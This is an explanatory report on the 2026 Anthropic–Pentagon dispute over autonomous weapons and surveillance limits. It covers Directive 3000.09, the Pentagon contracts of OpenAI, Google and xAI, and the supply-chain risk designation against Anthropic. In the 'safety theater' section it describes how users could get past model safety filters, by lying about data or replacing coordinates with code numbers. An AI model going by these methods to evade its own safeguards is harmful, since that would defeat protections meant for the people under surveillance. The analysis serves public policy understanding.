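The Pentagon defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) sets out the categories, and Just Security matches them to the more familiar terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

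| Pentagon category | Common name | The operator's part | Extra senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | Selects the target or group of targets | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack | Yes, except for some defensive uses against objects |
| Autonomous | Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

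The directive does not ban the weapons in the last row, though many people assume it does. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told reporters when it was revised that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes the same correction about US policy as a whole.

The central rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can satisfy this rule by studying the area, deciding that the weapon is suitable and switching it on. The weapon may then select its own targets, so the rule doesn't require a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what level of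 judgment is appropriate or who determines it.

The directive does require developers to show through extensive testing that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for instructions. Operators need controls they can understand and a way to turn functions off. For weapons that require the extra review, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development begins, and three must approve the weapon before anyone fields it. One of the first three is the under secretary for research and engineering, which is Michael's job.

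Michael's drone swarm example falls well within these rules. The directive exempts supervised systems from the senior review when they defend an occupied base against a sudden attack and target only objects. His missile example is less clear, because the exemption lists bases, vehicles and vessels but not whole countries. The target there is also a machine, though, so neither example has much to do with the usual worry that autonomous weapons will select and kill people. By Michael's own account, Anthropic was open to exceptions for both, so the examples are better evidence that its draft was too broad than that no limit could work.

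### Whether Claude is reliable enough

Amodei argued in February 2026 that frontier AI systems weren't yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine were vital to the defense of democracy, and that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to America's defense.

Amodei told interviewers, in remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. A language model learns its behavior from examples, so testers can try many situations and still miss one in which it behaves strangely. In an office, a person may notice a bad answer before it does harm. Nobody makes that check when a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, and an enemy will deliberately look for situations in which the model behaves strangely. Amodei added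 that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons can't be relied on to show the critical judgment of trained soldiers. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but said it had not accepted the offer.

A reasonable counterargument is that the Pentagon has long experience of testing autonomous weapons and could test Claude too, without taking the supplier's word for what the model can do. Yudilevich quotes Horowitz, by then out of government, as saying that the US military has used such weapons for more than 40 years. Testing might show that Claude is good enough for one narrow task, such as telling decoys from warheads, but not for another.

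But the older systems use technologies that are easier to test, and they usually do one job, so success with a radar-guided gun is weak evidence of how a general-purpose language model would perform. The January memorandum also makes the Pentagon's promise to test carefully less convincing. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so Hegseth's board could apparently waive parts of it, though the memorandum doesn't mention the directive. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, but the changes don't need congressional approval.

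Anthropic's limit seems to have had little practical effect on weapons at the time. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. Michael was more interested in future weapons. He told Pirate Wires that Golden Dome, a planned missile shield based partly in space, would need automation because nobody can station people in orbit to shoot down missiles in 90 seconds.

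The case for the weapons limit gets weaker as the models improve, and Amodei's reasoning implies that Anthropic should eventually lift it. The case for the surveillance limit gets stronger, because a more capable model would build better profiles of more people, which is what Anthropic was afraid of.

### Who decides how the military fights

The Pentagon gave the same main answer to both limits. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Fortune (2026) reported. A person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Michael wanted the government, not individual companies, to have the final say over how it used the technology.

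On a podcast in August, Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that when the Pentagon buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the maker doesn't get to say where it can fly. In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, CDR Salamander (2026), a military blogger who once planned operations in Kabul, found this argument persuasive. He likened Anthropic's terms to the "national caveats" that allied governments put on their troops in Afghanistan. Under those caveats, a planner might have 2,500 soldiers in a district but be able to send only 100 on combat missions. The blogger concluded that the military couldn't operate within Anthropic's constraints.

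This is a serious objection. Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei, and they didn't elect any company to decide how much surveillance is too much. If every supplier wrote its own rules, officers would also have to know the ethics policy of each company whose software they used.

Amodei agreed with much of the Pentagon's position. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. He also accepted that the Pentagon could choose contractors who suited it better. In his emails, he had repeatedly offered to help it move away from Claude.

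On the narrow point, Anthropic has the better argument. A company that won't sell its product for some purpose isn't commanding anyone, and the Pentagon can still buy elsewhere, as it did in May. Even the aircraft comparison helps Anthropic a little. Boeing doesn't choose missions, but aircraft makers do set limits on speed and load, and sensible buyers pay attention to them. The weapons limit is a roughly similar warning, although aircraft makers don't usually write their warnings into contracts as bans.

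The comparison does not support the surveillance limit. Even if Claude were excellent at building profiles of Americans, Anthropic would object because of what the profiles are for, which is a political judgment. Amodei came close to admitting this when he told CBS News that the law had not caught up and that, for now, AI companies were the ones who saw the technology "on the front line". People who trust Congress to catch up will find this presumptuous. Others may be glad that a company refused, but they might feel differently if a supplier whose politics they disliked did the same.

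Much also depends on how easily the Pentagon could have replaced Claude. A supplier that refuses a job comes close to holding a veto, whatever it intends, if the customer has no similar supplier to turn to. In February, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the classified networks, and Michael said he needed time to bring in others, so his worry was real for some months. Amodei's offer to keep Claude available during a handover addressed most of it, though the Pentagon would still have had to accept both limits until the replacements were ready.

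The offer also made the threats harder to justify. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Fortune that coercing a company into uses it considers unreliable would set "a very dangerous precedent". A former general accused the Pentagon of painting a "bullseye" on Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*). Even Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and a fierce rival of Amodei's, sided with Anthropic on the day of the deadline. He questioned the Pentagon's threats and suggested that most of the AI field had the same red lines, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

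### Critics who wanted stricter limits

Other critics thought Anthropic had asked for too little. The surveillance limit protects only Americans, and Amodei expressly supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. The weapons limit applies only when no human takes part in choosing and attacking targets. It allows a model to find targets, rank them and recommend strikes if an officer approves each strike, however quickly.

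In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He said that if Claude had, that would not have crossed the company's red lines.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole AI-assisted kill chain as a weapon system. A limit on autonomous weapons based on that definition would cover software that recommends targets, which Anthropic's limit did not. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) argued that keeping a human in the kill chain only partly addresses the danger that military AI poses to democracy.

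Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) warned AI companies in July that contract terms that appear to ban domestic surveillance can still leave the Pentagon "significant leeway" for it, and for lethal autonomous weapons with little human oversight. Warren added that outsiders could not assess such safeguards without seeing the full contracts. Her letter was about the companies that had signed, but her warning also applies to Anthropic's limits, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

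Warren's objection and the Pentagon's both point toward legislation. As of April, Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make commanders ultimately responsible for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make the phrase harder for a defense secretary to waive, but Human Rights Watch found the same phrase too vague.

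On June 5 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners had near-term deadlines by early December.

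## What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

xAI and OpenAI agreed to terms for classified work in February, and Google did so in late April. All three accepted some version of the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI and Google say they also kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the known wording is looser than what Anthropic wanted.

None of the three contracts is public in full. OpenAI has published passages it selected, and the government has released a copy of the company's classified-network contract with at least one important section blacked out. The wording of Google's contract comes from The Information, which relied on a single anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. None of the wording of xAI's contract is available, only press reports that the company accepted the Pentagon's standard. The first row of the table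 gives Anthropic's terms for comparison.

| Company | Date | Permitted use | Stated limits | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pentagon rejected its terms in February 2026 | Uses within Anthropic's usage policy | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, but only through the contract |
| xAI | Reported February 23 | "All lawful use" | None known | Unknown |
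| OpenAI | February 27; amendment announced March 2 | "All lawful purposes" | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, through its own filters and staff and by ending the contract |
| Google | April 27 | "Any lawful government purpose" | Reportedly not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Apparently only the Pentagon |

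### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

On February 23, a source said OpenAI and the Pentagon were still "not close to getting a deal", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). They signed one four days later, and Sam Altman announced it within hours of Hegseth saying he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The next day OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two are close to Anthropic's two limits, but the contract passages OpenAI printed below them set narrower limits. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", and forbid using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or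 Department policy requires human control". When the Pentagon handles private information for intelligence work, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and several other authorities, including Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies. It must also avoid "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

OpenAI argued that this was enough because the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. It also relied on protections beyond the contract's wording. Its models would run only in cloud data centers, behind a "safety stack" of filters that OpenAI controlled and could update. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. The company claimed that its agreement had more guardrails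 than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. It had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

Many people didn't believe the assurances. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Altman went back to Emil Michael to rework the contract. He told his staff on March 2 that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

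Under the amendment he announced that day, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. The amendment also records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially purchased personal data. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

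OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This could be the most valuable concession, since those agencies do much of the work that worries privacy advocates, but it doesn't appear in the clauses OpenAI published. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he didn't believe it was in the contract, because such a limit would keep the tools away from urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

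Axios reported on March 3 that the two sides had not formally signed the amendment. A day later Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", with three months set aside to settle the details.

### Google and xAI

Google signed an amendment to its existing Pentagon contract at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The same day, more than 600 of its employees published a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes".

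The letter had no visible effect. In 2018, a staff revolt that included several resignations had led Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. This time, Fortune (2026) reported, the company's leaders refused to change course. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, wrote after the news broke that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there.

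Google defended the deal, saying that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on "industry-standard" terms was a responsible way to support national security. It also said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

The reported contract gives Google few limits it can enforce. Both parties agree that Google's AI is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". But according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.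 Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, another DeepMind scientist, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His description is mostly right if The Information's account of the contract is accurate.

xAI said nothing in public about its terms and did not answer Axios' questions. The news of its deal came out on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, and it gave the Pentagon a second supplier for classified work, at least on paper.

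The three companies also differed in how willing they were to work on weapons. xAI bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI joined a bid only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Google dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. Google may therefore be stricter about what it builds than its contract is about how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

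### A surveillance case

A limit that merely repeats the law protects nobody. Whether these companies' limits do more than that depends on the case.

Suppose an analyst at a military command is investigating an American charity that may have ties to a foreign group on the US terrorism list. The command has bought phone location records, and the analyst asks an AI model which phones visited the charity's office last year and where their owners live. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* recounts. Special Operations Command is not an intelligence agency like the NSA, so OpenAI's exclusion of such agencies might not cover it.

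The government still considers such purchases legal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court extended its protection of location history to short periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, but that case, like *Carpenter*, was about compelled disclosure.

As far as is publicly known, xAI's terms permit the analyst's request. OpenAI's original terms probably did too. They required the Pentagon to follow authorities that, by the Pentagon's own reading, the analyst already follows, and they banned "unconstrained" monitoring without defining the constraints. EFF, a digital rights group, asked what the word meant, "and according to whom". The original terms also covered only "private information", which Axios noted would have left data from brokers unprotected.

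The analyst is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. The March amendment forbids this, even though the government thinks the law allows it.

One objection to this reading is that the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", could limit the ban to what the law already forbids. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that the phrase could instead reinforce the ban, but she leans toward the narrower view because the contract's structure leaves interpretation to the Pentagon. On that view, though, the sentence about purchased data would have no effect, since the Pentagon believes it may buy such data. Courts generally try to avoid readings that make a sentence of a contract pointless, so OpenAI probably did win something here beyond existing law.

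But it won little protection against accidental or incidental surveillance. Suppose the analyst instead asks the model to trace a foreign suspect's contacts, and gets back the home addresses and daily routines of 400 Americans. Nobody set out to track them, so the Pentagon could say the surveillance was neither intentional nor deliberate. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was "the get out of jail free card right there". Tillipman proposes defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products like these, or requiring special handling for them.

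Anthropic had apparently asked for something stricter. In a memo to staff, Dario Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He called this "very suspicious", because the phrase described exactly what the company feared most. This is only Amodei's account, but if accurate, it explains much of why OpenAI could reach an agreement when Anthropic could not. An auditor can check whether an analyst used bulk data, but OpenAI's limit depends on what the analyst intended.

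Google's reported clause is weaker still. The words "without appropriate human oversight and control" may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the clause might require no more oversight than an analyst reading the model's output.

### A weapons case

A commander might study an area ten kilometers wide, then launch a group of armed drones to hunt for enemy artillery there for up to two hours. An AI model in a distant data center could receive the drones' video, pick the targets and order each strike without anyone's approval. Under Directive 3000.09 this would be a fully autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon may field after testing and senior review, but Anthropic's limit would have barred the use of Claude in it.

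OpenAI's clause probably wouldn't keep its models out. It applies only where law or policy "requires human control". The directive calls for appropriate human judgment, which the commander could exercise before the launch. In this case the contract adds no restriction beyond current policy.

OpenAI's contract might add a constraint if Pentagon policy changes. Amodei warned in his memo that Hegseth could rewrite the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons by himself, so they were not "a real constraint". OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, and that the Pentagon would still have to meet those standards after a change. In June, Trump ordered an update of the autonomous weapons directive within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego then asked Hegseth how he would protect American troops from the risks of the "compressed" rewrite, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker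 questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The published text supports OpenAI's answer only in part. One sentence requires rigorous testing and cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, so that requirement should still apply if the directive is rewritten. But the sentence about human control mentions only "Department policy", with no date. If Hegseth removed a requirement for human control, OpenAI would need an unpublished part of the contract to back up its claim. The consequences could also be quick because, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

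OpenAI's stronger argument is that it supplies its models only through the cloud. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, so a weapon that has to work alone needs a model on board, and OpenAI isn't providing one. That excludes many plausible weapons, but not the drones in this example while their radio link works. OpenAI therefore seems to overstate its case when it says that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the device.

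Google's reported clause is worded more broadly than OpenAI's because it mentions target selection. But "appropriate human oversight and control" sounds much like the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon would decide what is appropriate. If the commander's preparations satisfy the directive, they would probably satisfy Google's contract too.

### Technical safeguards and the charge of "safety theater"

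Even a well-written limit can be enforced too late to prevent harm. Tillipman says that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier who objects to a government action must usually keep working and seek compensation afterward. The "other transaction agreements" the Pentagon used for AI prototypes in 2025 don't guarantee even that procedure. OpenAI could end its contract, but by then the analyst would have the addresses. Tillipman therefore thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's deal, since a filter can block a request before it causes harm.

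Amodei criticized such filters in a 1,600-word memo that he wrote within hours of OpenAI's announcement, before the March amendment, and sent to more than 2,000 employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes his estimate that safeguards of this kind are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model has no way to verify whether a person will approve a strike, or whether a data set came from willing customers or a dubious broker, and that a user can get past a refusal by lying about the data. He said that Palantir had offered Anthropic a similar filter, apparently believing that Anthropic just needed something to placate its unhappy employees.

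In the location example, a filter could infer from coordinates in Ohio that the phones were probably in the United States, but not whether their owners were Americans or whether a judge had issued a warrant. An analyst could also replace the coordinates with code numbers before uploading the file. Filters can catch careless or blatant misuse, but they are poor protection against a determined user.

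OpenAI had published most of its reply before the memo leaked. It said it didn't rely on filters alone, because engineers with clearances might notice what a filter missed, and the contract and existing law provided further protection. It also criticized other AI companies for loosening their models' safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. That is a fair point against Anthropic, whose two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic wanted the stricter wording, but if OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI got better means of enforcement. It is not publicly known how much of the classified work its engineers can see.

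The memo did Amodei some harm. In it, he called OpenAI's employees "gullible" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies", although many of those employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic. On March 5 he apologized for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). He did not withdraw the technical argument.

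OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI keeps control of the safety stack, whose filters could block something legal. Tillipman asks whether the Pentagon's right of use or OpenAI's control would then prevail. Hegseth called in January for models free of such restrictions, which suggests the Pentagon would say its right of use does.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract papers, released in September, for an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. The expanded version included work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which one paper defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Another indicates that OpenAI agreed to it on February 6, three weeks before the classified deal.

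OpenAI says it rejected that phrase when the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, and that the signed contract leaves it out. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, told The Intercept hours later to disregard that, and said days afterward that the document was not the final version. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. The lawyer promised a correct copy but gave no date. The government blacked out all the text under the same heading in the February 27 contract for classified networks.

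OpenAI's denial is specific and plausible, but the papers don't settle whether it is true. A low refusal rate wouldn't prove much by itself, since Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to refuse less often when handling classified documents. OpenAI's own account does establish that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, and that OpenAI was able to decline the request at that point.

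Altman told employees in March that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". But he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

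## The supply-chain risk designation and the ban on contractors

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, before the 5:00 p.m. deadline that Pete Hegseth had set, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth posted on X at 5:14 p.m., according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

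The two posts, and the formal designations and removal order that followed the next week, bound different people and forbade different things. Part of Hegseth's post had no legal basis.

| Measure | Whom it bound | What it forbade | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | Federal agencies | All use of Anthropic's technology, after a six-month phase-out at agencies such as the Pentagon | None cited |
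| Hegseth's post, February 27 | On its face, every company doing business with the military | "Any commercial activity with Anthropic" | None, as the government later conceded |
| Section 3252 designation, March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products in purchases for national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 |
| Section 4713 designation, March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products in work on any Pentagon contract | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
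| Removal order, March 5 or 6 | Pentagon offices and, through their contracts, suppliers | Anthropic's products on Pentagon systems after 180 days | Internal order from the chief information officer |

### The posts of February 27

Trump called Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs" and said the government would not do business with them again. He threatened to force the company to comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it was unhelpful during the six-month phase-out.

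Trump cited no law in the post, but presidents routinely direct their agencies, and the agencies treated it as binding. The post placed no duty on private companies. Anthropic later argued in the California case that Trump had no power to shut a supplier out of the whole government. This was one of the few arguments it lost there, although Judge Lin ruled against the order on other grounds.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which at that point was only an instruction to his own staff. But he also wrote that, effective immediately, nobody who did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

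Taken literally, the ban could have ruined Anthropic. The company disclosed in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least a tenth of its stock. Both also sell to the military, so they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Amazon would have had to stop hosting Claude, even for customers with no connection to the government.

Neither supply-chain law gives a defense secretary the power to impose the contractor ban. The government's lawyers told Lin in March that the ban had no legal effect and that no reasonable person could have thought otherwise, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*. But a cautious contractor had good reason to obey it. Hegseth had called his decision final, and the Northern District of California noted that he had still not withdrawn it by late August. The government wouldn't agree to a court order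 blocking the ban, and its lawyer said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". The Pentagon can also quietly stop giving a company new contracts.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Anthropic received the designations on March 4 in two letters, each under a different law. Disputes under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, as Lawfare explained.

Congress passed the older law, now Section 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Congress passed Section 4713 in 2018 with Kaspersky, a Russian software company, and the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE in mind. Anthropic knew of no earlier public use of Section 4713, but it knew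 of one use of the wider 2018 act, against a Swiss company with ties to Russia.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
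| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology in general, including cloud services |
| Warning to the supplier | None required by the statute | 30 days to respond, unless the case is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

These small differences in wording gave the Pentagon a stronger case against Anthropic under Section 4713. It is hard to call an American supplier with a Top Secret clearance an "adversary" for refusing to sign a contract, but Section 4713 covers "any person." "Subvert" also suggests secretly undermining a system, while "manipulate" might cover a developer that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks.

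Anthropic replied that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should mean something similar. This is a common way to read a statute, and it fits Congress's concerns in 2018. But if Congress had wanted to cover only enemies, it could have written "adversary" again. The Pentagon later lost under Section 3252 and won under Section 4713, though the two cases differed in other ways.

Both laws require the defense secretary to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Under Section 3252, he must first consult procurement officials, and must tell the relevant congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why he rejected them. The Pentagon's regulations also require a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

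Section 4713 gives the supplier more protection. The Pentagon's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend action, with an assessment showing a significant risk. The supplier then receives notice of the recommendation and, normally, the information behind it. It has 30 days to respond before the secretary decides. In an urgent case, the secretary can act first and give notice as soon as practicable.

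Hegseth did much of this in reverse. He announced the result on Friday, Emil Michael supplied the risk assessment on Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. Michael, who was not the under secretary for intelligence, later said that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for supply-chain assessments involving AI. That may be true, but he was also assessing a company he had spent months arguing with as the Pentagon's chief negotiator.

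The six identical letters Hegseth sent to congressional committees did not discuss milder measures. Michael later declared that the Pentagon had considered some, but he didn't name them. The obvious milder options were to cancel Anthropic's contract, decline to sign another, or have Palantir and other contractors replace Claude. The government answered that its ordinary powers were not enough to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned this problem in his assessment, and the ordinary rules already contain some ways to exclude subcontractors.

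Hegseth's only explanation of the urgency was one sentence declaring that an urgent national security interest existed. The letter Anthropic received contained no facts about the risk and didn't mention the urgent procedure. Anthropic first saw the assessment on March 19, hours before the Pentagon's reply was due in the Washington case.

Anthropic argued that the danger couldn't be urgent if the Pentagon meant to keep using Claude for six months. That argument goes a little too far, because a customer may need time to replace a product it depends on and still want to stop buying more of it immediately. But the Pentagon could have stopped buying more during a 30-day notice period without designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

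### The 180-day removal order

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a memo with instructions for carrying out the designations. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the memo was dated March 6 and went to senior leaders the following Monday. The Northern District of California dated it March 5, but March 6 is probably right, since Reuters and Anthropic's brief also give that date.

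Davies told every part of the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days, and to take them off its lists of approved products. Because the order was internal, it applied to suppliers through their contracts, and contracting officers had to add the restriction to current and future ones.

She allowed for exceptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). An office could apply only for mission-critical work with no workable alternative, and had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. This was sensible planning, but it also meant that the most sensitive operations, where sabotage would do the most damage, were the most likely to keep Claude.

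Hegseth's original six-month period would have ended on August 27, and Davies' first memo moved the deadline to September 2. Breaking Defense (2026) then obtained a second memo from her, stamped April 2, that moved it to September 29. The memos were nearly identical in wording, but the second omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

Lin's preliminary injunction, which she had delayed by seven days, also took effect on April 2. It blocked the Section 3252 designation but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. Davies probably dropped the phrase to make the order read as an ordinary change of supplier, though the Pentagon didn't respond to Breaking Defense's questions.

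### A contractor that uses Claude for two jobs

Suppose a company makes missiles for the Pentagon. It has built Claude into the software that plans the missiles' routes, and its accounts department uses Claude to maintain the payroll software.

Trump's post was addressed to agencies, so it didn't require this company to do anything. Hegseth's post, read literally, required the company to end both uses immediately, because a subscription for the accounts department is commercial activity with Anthropic even if that department does no military work.

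The Section 3252 designation would remove Claude from the route-planning software, because a national security system includes equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It would not affect the payroll program, because the company's payroll isn't part of a Pentagon system and the regulations also exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract".

Section 4713 leads to the same answers for a different reason. TechNet's brief explained that a standard clause in federal contracts extends such a designation to anything the contractor uses "as part of the performance of" the contract. Planning missile routes is clearly part of performing a missile contract, but paying staff usually isn't, though that would be less clear if the same software produced the timesheets the company uses to bill the Pentagon.

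The engineers could remove Claude from the missile software but still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write it, so that the finished program contains no part of Claude. The Pentagon's lawyers told Lin in March that this would be acceptable. Earlier that month, the Pentagon had told the D.C. Circuit that contractors may not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts". Both statements could be correct, because Lin's case concerned only Section 3252 and the D.C. Circuit's concerned the broader Section 4713. But a company subject to both designations had to follow the stricter one, so relying on the lawyers' answer to Lin would have been dangerous.

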